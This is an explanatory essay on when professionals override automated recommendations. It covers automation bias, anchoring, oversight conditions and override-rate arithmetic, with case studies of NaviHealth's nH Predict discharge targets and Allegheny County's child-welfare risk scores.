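# What restores professional judgment against automated recommendations under ethical tension and institutional pressure

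## What it means for a professional to take back judgment from an automated recommendation

An automated recommendation is a score, ranking, prediction or piece of advice from software that a person should consider before deciding. Physicians, judges, insurance reviewers, recruiters and child-welfare workers now receive one before many of their decisions. The software may estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, mark a suspicious patch on a scan or sort job applicants from best to worst. Employers usually leave the final decision to a human, sometimes because the law requires it, on the theory that a trained person will catch the software's mistakes. Whether that happens depends partly on how the advice affects people's thinking and partly on how their workplace treats those who disagree with the software.

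Re-engagement means a professional's return to weighing a case on its own evidence after, or instead of, accepting the recommendation. No established theory goes by that name, though researchers use the verb in much this sense. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) discusses re-engaging decision-makers who have slipped into the role of passive supervisor. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, right or wrong, and it can happen with or without re-engagement. A radiologist who rereads a scan from scratch has re-engaged even if she ends up agreeing with the software. If a colleague rejects every third flag out of irritation, those rejections are overrides, but he hasn't weighed the evidence in each case.

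### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is following a tool's recommendation, or taking its silence to mean nothing is wrong, when available evidence contradicts it. Much of the early research came from aviation. In a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Psychologists call this an error of commission. An error of omission is failing to act because the tool gave no warning, as when a pilot on autopilot lets the altitude drift because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the change.

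Automation bias, by definition, means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, so a pilot who follows a bad instruction that nothing contradicts has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count evidence as available only if someone with the normal expertise for the role could recognise the contradiction by making a proper effort. Facts that would take a reviewer unreasonably long to reach do not qualify.

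They then distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, a person follows the tool without looking at available evidence. In the strong form, she sees that the evidence contradicts the tool but follows it anyway. They call this deference, meaning that she gives the system's judgment more authority than her own simply because of where it comes from.

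For the weak form, they cite a 2017 study by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. For the strong form, they cite a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Time pressure did not make the bad switches more frequent, but it made them more harmful.

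An unsure expert who trusts a good tool over her own judgment may be acting sensibly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the tool's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy and knows that the tool's data contain too few gig workers, but still accepts its high-risk label because it is usually right. Their reply is more convincing for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to doubt the tool in this case, than for the pathologists, who could not tell the bad switches from the good ones at the time. The pathologists' split of 38 to 29 could also easily be chance.

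A trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024 gives cleaner evidence, although the players were not professionals at work. Each player first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

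The two forms of deference probably need different remedies. A professional who never opened the file needs time and a reason to open it. More information will do little for one who read the file and complied anyway, because the problem is how much weight she gives the tool relative to her own reading.

Anchoring is the influence of a number or answer already seen on a later judgment, and it can affect people who don't particularly trust the tool. Suppose an insurance assessor sees a software estimate of $4,000, thinks it too low and settles on $4,500. She has overridden the software, but if she would have written $7,000 without seeing its estimate, her answer still depends more on that estimate than on the damage. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a judge who sees a high reoffending score next to the defendant's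 file. People in that position tend to notice the facts that fit the score. One attempt to reduce anchoring is cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before accepting advice, most often by having them record their own answer first. But Holmberg and colleagues point out that the person then reads the tool's output while anchored on her own prediction.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

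A clear-headed reviewer still can't prevent harm if she has no way to act. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology, take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that four conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a person to do this reliably: some action open to her would avert the harm, she knows of that action, she is able to carry it out, and she wants to.

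| Condition | What it requires | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Her action makes a real difference to the system or its effects | A recruiter puts a rejected applicant back on the list, and the applicant gets an interview |
| Access to the relevant information | She knows enough about the case, the tool and her options to tell when to step in | A physician can open the full chart and knows which patients the tool handles badly |
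| Self-control | She can choose any of the actions open to her and follow through | A claims reviewer is rested and has few enough files to keep her mind on each |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected | A welfare officer cares whether the benefit decision is right, beyond clearing the queue |

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If a company puts a reviewer's name on a decision but denies her the power or the information to change it, she is neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for the outcome. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of this arrangement, in which people are held responsible without the means to prevent harm and everyone else is under the illusion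 that a human is in control.

Sterz and colleagues support the conditions with conceptual argument and did not test them in workplaces. They deliberately leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because what counts as either differs between a factory robot and an admissions office. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

The scheme fits one common situation awkwardly, in which a reviewer can override a recommendation but may lose her bonus for doing so. Sterz and colleagues separate pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button, from options that are real but unattractive, and her override looks like a real option. She then has the power to change the outcome, so the threat must instead harm her self-control or her intentions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions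 handle personal data, restates the conditions but replaces self-control with agency. It adds that operators can exercise agency only if they do not fear consequences from their employer for overriding. This wording is more useful for a study of workplaces, though it blurs the distinction between being unable to act and being afraid to.

### Pressure, ethical tension and the shifting of responsibility

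Institutional pressure covers the targets, workload, discipline, hierarchy or liability that deter professionals from departing from the recommendation. Poland's public employment offices had several of these pressures between 2014 and 2019, when they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support each received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

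In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), which compared tax data with welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to stop the bad ones. But performance targets rewarded volume. The EDPS therefore classes the case as a failure of fitting intentions, though it adds that management had shaped those intentions.

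Some pressures can either strengthen or weaken a reviewer's judgment. Sterz and colleagues note that a duty to explain decisions can make her more attentive. But a duty to file a report after each override may lead her to accept a doubtful output.

Following an automated recommendation to avoid professional risk differs from automation bias because it doesn't require overtrusting the software. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers thought risk-assessment tools were not especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. They also cite NarxCare, American software that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse. Physicians who prescribe against its recommendations may become known as overprescribers and even put their licences at risk. Training these professionals to be more sceptical would change little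 if they are already sceptical.

Ethical tension is a conflict between what the recommendation or employer favours and what the professional thinks she owes the person affected. A human resources manager feels it when she must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness, but can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. The tension gives her a reason to look at the ranking again, though it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. She can also relieve the discomfort without looking again, by deciding that she isn't responsible for the outcome.

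That move is central to the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. The theory holds that people keep to their moral standards largely because they expect to reproach themselves if they do not, and that several habits of mind can switch off this self-reproach. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes two that carry over easily to office work. In displacement of responsibility, people see their acts as dictated by an authority and so do not feel responsible for the results. In diffusion of responsibility, the division of labour splits a harmful act into small jobs that each look harmless, and workers focus on doing their own job efficiently. Bandura also distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. An employee can have a strong sense of the first without any of the second, and so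 may well be both highly conscientious and morally disengaged.

The evidence comes largely from obedience research. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter ordered participants to give what they believed were painful electric shocks, and took responsibility for the consequences. Fewer participants obeyed to the end as the victim's suffering became more visible and personal. In an experiment of Bandura's own, participants punished more harshly when a group shared the decision, and more mildly when they had heard the recipients described in human terms. By analogy, meeting the patient restrains a reviewer in a way that seeing only a file number does not. The analogy is loose, since giving shocks in a laboratory is very different from deciding on benefits, and the authority in those studies was a person rather than an automated system.

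Evidence that software can take the authority's place is thinner. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) reports that participants took less explicit responsibility for moral decisions when interacting with an AI, although an implicit measure of their sense of agency rose in morally hard situations. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes such tools as "moral buffers" because practitioners feel less answerable for decisions while remaining legally accountable for them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations that came with reasons swayed moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other people did, while unexplained ones had less influence. This result fits displacement of responsibility rather poorly, because participants may have made the reasons part of their own thinking.

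Following a rule or a score therefore does not prove disengagement. A workable test, from *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* (2026), is whether the appeal to authority ends or supports a person's moral deliberation.

### Why the number of overrides says little

The override rate is the easiest figure for an employer to collect when checking whether reviewers exercise judgment. An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS cites this as a reason to ask whether the officers judged independently. The figure supports no stronger conclusion, because it would result either from officers rubber-stamping almost everything or from careful officers using a tool that was right 95% of the time.

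Two other rates are more informative. The detection rate is the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that the human overrides, and the wrongful override rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the human overrides. Both come from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to oversight. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence.

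Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers override 60.

| | Tool wrong | Tool right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override | 20 | 40 |
| Reviewers accept | 80 | 860 |

The override rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The detection rate is 20 in 100, or 20%, and the wrongful override rate is 40 in 900, or 4.4%. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. The reviewers therefore raise the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 120, since they miss 80 of the tool's errors and add 40 of their own.

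These reviewers had some ability to spot mistakes. Had they picked their 60 cases at random, they would have overridden about 6 wrong recommendations and 54 right ones, for a total of 148 errors. Their overrides still added more errors than they removed, because right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones nine to one. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *w* the wrongful override rate, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. That is lower than *e* only when *d*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, which means more than half of all overrides must be of wrong recommendations. Here the detection rate would have to be more than nine times the wrongful override rate, but it is only four and a half times. If 45 of the same 60 overrides had been of wrong recommendations, the total would have fallen to 70 errors, with the override rate still at 6%.

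Re-engagement therefore helps only if it is selective. Reviewers who are encouraged to override more freely, but are no better at spotting errors, will reject more correct recommendations along with more wrong ones. More caution would barely help the reviewers in the example either. Under the standard signal detection model, people with their sensitivity could reduce errors by less than one per 1,000 cases, even at the best possible threshold. Any larger gain would have to come from better information, more time or greater skill.

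Some errors are often more harmful than others, but the counts above treat them all as equally bad. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm that the human intervention introduces. If a missed case of violence is much worse than an unnecessary precaution, catching 20 cases may justify 40 needless precautions. In the example, the reviewers prevent as much harm as they add when each error they catch is twice as harmful as each one they introduce.

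## Rehabilitation reviewers at NaviHealth told to match the predicted discharge date

NaviHealth, which manages rehabilitation care for American health insurers, measured its staff partly by how closely patients' stays matched a software prediction. A nurse or therapist who got a patient extra days therefore worsened her own figures, even if the patient needed the time. Most public knowledge of the practice comes from four stories by Casey Ross and Bob Herman, published in 2023 in the health news outlet STAT and reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Ross and Herman relied on internal documents and a handful of current and former employees, nearly all anonymous. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, has owned NaviHealth since 2020 and denies using the software to refuse care.

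The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital, provided the patient needs skilled care every day. Medicare Advantage plans must cover the same services, but they review each case during the stay and stop paying when they judge that the patient no longer qualifies. An insurer saves money whenever a stay ends sooner, which can also be good for the patient. For decades nursing homes made money by keeping people longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower.

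### How the software produced a date

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates a patient's length of stay from what happened to similar patients in a database of about six million. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation, and answers questions about daily life, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software then produces a six-page report, which includes the expected hours of therapy and a target discharge date. Staff ran it while the patient was in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing home. STAT describes one coordinator entering the details of a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The software estimated 17 days, and the coordinator, who had seen such estimates for years, immediately doubted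 it.

The estimate describes a typical patient, so it will be too short for many people even if it is right on average. It also reflects how long earlier patients stayed, which can differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out to STAT that some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay or have poor insurance. The software treats their departures like anyone else's. By 2023 NaviHealth had published no study of how well the predictions performed.

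### From estimate to denial

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman who lived alone, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. NaviHealth, which managed nursing home care for her insurer, Security Health Plan, repeatedly cited the estimate when assessing whether she still qualified for coverage. Two days before the insurer denied further coverage, a NaviHealth physician cited it again in concluding that she had recovered enough. The insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from that month recorded pain at the top of the scale and showed that she could not dress herself or get to the bathroom without help. She spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, to continue her care. More than a year later a federal judge called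 the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found it owed her thousands of dollars.

Clinical judgment could have changed the outcome at several points. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), with its sworn declarations, sets out the formal procedure. The coordinator works with the patient and the nursing home and uses nH Predict to help set the date of the next review, though she decides the schedule. At the review she collects the records and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician. She is not allowed to deny coverage herself. The physician reads the patient's clinical information and decides whether the stay still meets Medicare's criteria. A patient who disagrees with the decision can appeal.

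In Walter's case, the notes contained evidence against the estimate. If the physician followed the estimate despite that evidence, that was automation bias. But the physician may have reached the conclusion some other way and cited the estimate as support, and the published details don't show which happened.

Former coordinators described their power differently to STAT, saying that the physician made the final decision on extra days and that most of their requests for an extension failed. If they are right, coordinators could rarely use their formal authority to approve a longer stay.

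### A prediction turned into a target

Walter's denial came before UnitedHealth's Optum division bought NaviHealth in May 2020. Former employees said managers gave them less room to depart from the predicted date after the purchase. Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022 the company expected coordinators to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%.

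The company calculated the margin on the total days for all of a coordinator's patients. If the software allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay no more than 101. A coordinator could in principle keep one of them for six extra days, but only if the other nine stays were shorter than allotted by at least five days in total.

With a margin that thin, many coordinators would miss the target by chance. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but patients' actual needs vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. A coordinator with 27 patients (one real caseload in 2023), each predicted to stay 17 days, would miss the target about 46% of the time even if every patient left on exactly the right day. With 300 patients over a year, she would still miss it about 36% of the time. Her surest way to meet the target would be to get patients out on or before the predicted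 date.

A NaviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not determine any individual patient's care. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into the reasons if a coordinator missed it. Across a whole company, 1% is a sensible check on whether predictions are right on average, but the documents list the target among one coordinator's own goals for the year, and a staff presentation tracked coordinators' results against it each month. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only former employee named in the November 2023 story, said her managers held her personally to 3% and later to 1%.

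NaviHealth also told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date predicted, so anyone who wanted more days for a patient had to interrupt a process already under way. Managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. Former coordinators said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the length-of-stay target. NaviHealth fired Lynch in spring 2023. She said she had missed paperwork deadlines as well as the target, so her dismissal is weak evidence that missing the target alone could get someone fired.

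One training document covered how coordinators should answer a nurse who argued that a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to say that the prediction was already based on a comparison with similar people around the country. The document followed this with the question, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth's spokesperson said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair if the coordinator has time to listen to the answer, since a specific fact about the patient is the best reason to depart from an average. But the coordinator with 27 patients had 40 in one recent week, and told STAT that nobody could gather everything needed at that pace.

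The target also made the software's accuracy harder to judge. When staff work to discharge patients on the predicted day, actual stays will match the predictions even if the predictions are too short. If those stays enter the database, later patients may get short estimates because earlier ones left early.

### The patients on intravenous antibiotics

The clearest disagreements came in 2021, when staff in at least two states noticed that physicians were ending payment for seriously ill patients whom coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. In two cases that employees raised in internal messages, the patient still needed days of intravenous antibiotics when the predicted date arrived. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as a skilled service, so the coordinators had a strong argument under the criteria the company says it applies. A lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, which helps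 patients with their coverage, cautioned that nobody could say without all the details whether the denials broke Medicare law.

These coordinators had fully re-engaged. They had read the chart, seen that it contradicted the prediction and recommended a longer stay, in one case twice. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, they had the information and the intentions but lacked the power. When they complained that one physician kept overturning them, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting their cases. A senior manager later told STAT that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

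Current staffing may be one reason a physician would skip the file. UnitedHealth Group says NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and other front-line reviewers and about 122 full-time physicians, or around 16 reviewers for each physician who can issue a denial. The number of cases each physician decides in a day is not public.

Staff spoke of their part in the denials with some shame. A former chart reviewer described being "part of this gear that's turning, that's grinding out savings". Lynch got used to telling angry relatives that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the decision. Her explanation resembles the displacement of responsibility in Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, but it also described the procedure accurately. It doesn't seem to have eased her conscience, as she said she found it hard to meet patients' eyes when she visited.

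Several former employees found the software useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs, and one supported it because it was meant to get people home sooner. They objected to the use of its predicted discharge date as a target.

STAT's sources were a few people from a company that now employs about 2,300 clinicians, and those with a grievance were probably the most likely to talk. The documents confirm the target but don't show how often managers punished anyone for missing it, or how many extensions physicians refused.

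### The company's reply

UnitedHealth has changed its position little since 2023. It calls nH Predict a guide that helps families and caregivers plan for a patient's needs, and says that only physicians deny coverage, based on Medicare's criteria. It told STAT it was false that NaviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care.

Much of this could be true even if the former employees' accounts are accurate. A physician could apply Medicare's criteria in every denial, and the target could still affect which cases reached her, when, and how hard the coordinator argued for the patient. The rule that only a physician may deny coverage doesn't remove the pressure on the person who assembles the file.

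The company's own evidence also links the prediction more closely to some denials than the word "guide" suggests. In a sworn declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's memorandum, a NaviHealth vice-president states that from 2019 until May 2023, staff who reviewed requests for nursing home admission ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request to a physician. They therefore ran it for exactly the requests that might be denied. The company's lawyers add that physicians never relied on the tool to deny these requests, but the paragraph of the declaration they cite contains no such statement. A physician who saw the estimate first could also have anchored on it without meaning to.

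### Complaints, disclosure and appeals

The 2021 complaints seem to have changed little inside the company. Employees then gave STAT's reporters documents and internal messages and demonstrated the software on real patients, with the names hidden, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

In May 2023, two months after the first story, NaviHealth stopped running nH Predict for admission requests. In November it lifted separate rules that had stopped front-line reviewers from approving rehabilitation for certain groups, including most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. Reviewers had had to send those requests to a physician, who employees said usually refused them. One reviewer told STAT that managers had restricted staff and then suddenly given them freedom to approve. The company attributed the November change to an internal review, but the change came shortly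 before federal audits of such denials began, and outside pressure would explain that timing at least as well.

Patients' appeals had a more mixed effect. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, had his stay extended in July 2022 when his wife won two appeals against NaviHealth's denials. NaviHealth issued a third denial days after the second win, and she lost that appeal. He went home with a fever, and the next morning he did not know who he was. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. A former coordinator said her supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could restart its review. She said another denial almost always followed. NaviHealth's spokesperson said repeat denials can have good reasons, such as when an obstacle to going home has been removed.

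Supervisors also held patients' appeals against individual coordinators. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. This gave staff another reason to discourage appeals, which are meant to protect patients.

### What the Senate's figures and the reversal rates can prove

UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to an October 2024 report on Medicare Advantage denials by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, quotes this as the report's main figure for the company. The rise coincides with the arrival of NaviHealth, which began working for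 UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. The figures fit the plaintiffs' account, but they don't show how much of the rise the software caused. NaviHealth also brought its own staff and rules, and UnitedHealth says that it uses nH Predict only for nursing homes, while post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals.

A more widely quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The industry critic Wendell Potter explains in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered that this figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, the other 99,800 denials would remain unexamined, so the true share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

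Even when patients appeal a larger share of refusals, the range of possible error rates narrows only a little. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals. At 80%, between about 10% and 98% of all refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate would overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal.

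Appeals can also reach the wrong decision. Dolores Millam's doctor had told her to keep weight off a broken leg for at least six weeks, but she lost coverage soon after the 15 days that the software had predicted. She lost her first two appeals before a judge ordered full payment.

nH Predict's error is the gap between the number of days it estimates and the number the patient needed. Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not measure that gap, because a physician makes the denial decision later and could make a good or bad one regardless of the estimate's accuracy. Nobody has published the data needed to calculate how often staff caught estimates that were too short, or how often they sought extra days for someone who was ready to leave. The antibiotics cases suggest that departing from the prediction could improve decisions, but they don't show whether it usually did.

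### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His family and the family of another deceased patient sued in November 2023. Other patients and families joined the suit later, and the plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict. They allege that the company let the software determine coverage and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from its predictions.

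In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue. They concern whether the company kept the promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court doesn't have to decide whether each patient deserved more care.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted. In March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the software's goals and on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. She also ordered records of coordinators' and physicians' evaluations, pay and discipline going back to November 2017, which could show how much pressure they were under to meet the target.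 UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. Elkins cited the Senate report to explain why the documents were relevant, but she expressly postponed deciding whether nH Predict determined coverage.

That was still open in September 2026. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a December 31 deadline for the plaintiffs to request certification and an approximate trial-ready date of December 2027. Both dates may be delayed, since Elkins extended one deadline on September 1 and asked the two sides to propose new dates for others.

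### Medicare's own pilot

Since January 2024 federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and Medicare officials have said that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment. Several states also require a clinician to review denials. In January 2026 Medicare started a six-year pilot in its traditional programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies in the pilot use AI to help review requests for services that officials consider prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), Medicare promises that licensed clinicians will decide every recommendation for non-payment, using standardised and evidence-based procedures.

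NaviHealth had a similar rule, so the promise alone is little evidence of how freely the clinicians can disagree with the software. The companies can collect up to 20% of the savings associated with denied claims, which gives them a reason to prefer clinicians who seldom approve what the software would refuse. It is not publicly known whether the companies set targets for the clinicians or how long they allow for each case.

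The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued in March 2026 for records on the pilot's safeguards and performance, after Medicare allegedly failed to answer its request. It alleges that approval rates in Texas fall far below the roughly 92% typical of Medicare Advantage. One would expect a lower rate from a programme aimed at suspect services, so the rate alone isn't evidence that the clinicians are rubber-stamping refusals. Better evidence would be how often they reject the software's recommendation to refuse payment, and how many refusals in a random sample of those they let stand are later reversed.

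## Child-welfare call screeners who overrode faulty risk scores

When someone reports a child to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff must decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score to help them decide, and for more than a year a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Researchers could not ethically have fed false scores to a child-abuse hotline as an experiment, so the fault gave them a rare chance to see how trained people treat bad recommendations in real cases. Unlike NaviHealth's coordinators, hotline supervisors could overrule the software themselves.

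### The call, the records and the score

A call screener asks the caller, often a teacher or a relative, what happened and how the child lives, for example whether there is food in the fridge and whether the parents have drug problems. She then looks the family up in the county's records of earlier child-welfare reports, criminal history and use of public services such as mental health care. The records contain hundreds of items, too many for her to weigh systematically on every call.

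State law requires the county to investigate the most serious reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate most of the others, which sometimes reflect poverty more than mistreatment. The county received more than 10,000 of these less serious calls in 2016, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017).

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. Its first version used two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Neither model used what the caller had just said. The screen displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

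If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. A supervisor could still decline but had to document her reasons. Lower scores had no such rule.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how the screener usually gathered the facts, assessed the danger and made a recommendation before running the tool. The supervisor then read the whole report with the score attached and made the decision. For the screener, this order worked much like cognitive forcing, because she reached her own view before she saw the score.

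### What workers did with the wrong scores

Some scores were wrong because database queries that fed the tool returned zero when the family's records contained something else, leaving it with an incomplete history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one on the screen. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the county had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. A "correct" score is only what the model would have produced from the proper data, and it could still be a poor guide to the child's safety.

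After the tool was introduced, workers changed which reports they investigated. The overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could handle. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

However, they did not simply follow the displayed score. When it was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports for which it was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been the same if workers had relied on the score alone. Reports that should have carried the mandatory flag led to an investigation about equally often whatever the screen displayed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

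Workers resisted scores less when they were too high. The top band was the only one in which they investigated overestimated reports noticeably less often than correctly scored ones. They investigated 66% of all reports that displayed the mandatory flag and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken flags. They investigated roughly 71% of the reports that deserved the flag, so they seem to have overridden about 29% of the correct flags.

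Measured against the correct score, workers overrode 43% of mistaken flags (the detection rate) and about 29% of correct ones (the wrongful override rate). They could tell mistaken flags from correct ones to some extent, but more than half of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation. "Wrongful" is too harsh for many of the 29%, because a family can deserve a high score and still not need a visit.

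It is less clear whether workers noticed that particular scores were wrong. Someone who ignored the score and judged only from the call and the records would also have investigated the underestimated families more often, because their histories were more worrying. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that workers did not ignore the tool altogether. But the rate was just as high for reports whose displayed score was far too low, so the displayed scores cannot explain the whole rise. Perhaps the tool's arrival made workers pay more attention to family history.

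The recalculated scores are also imperfect because they came from records that had since changed. For instance, an investigation may identify a different perpetrator, which would change the recalculated score only for families that workers chose to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

The decisions of the caseworkers who visited the families provide a partial check on the screeners' judgment. Among investigated reports in the 11 to 15 score band, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Caseworkers do not see the score, so they were not agreeing with the software. But they could have shared the screeners' assumptions about which families need help.

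### Information from outside the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why workers resisted the errors, but after discussing it with county staff, they suggest several reasons. The most important is that workers still had the information from the call and direct access to the records. When the fault turned an item of family history into a zero, the true entry was still in the county's system, so a screener who had looked the family up had already seen it.

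Without independent information, a professional can judge only whether a score looks odd. Such information reaches her by some route other than the tool. At the hotline, workers could catch calculation errors because the records held the correct values for the tool's inputs. The call also gave them facts that the model would have missed even when working perfectly.

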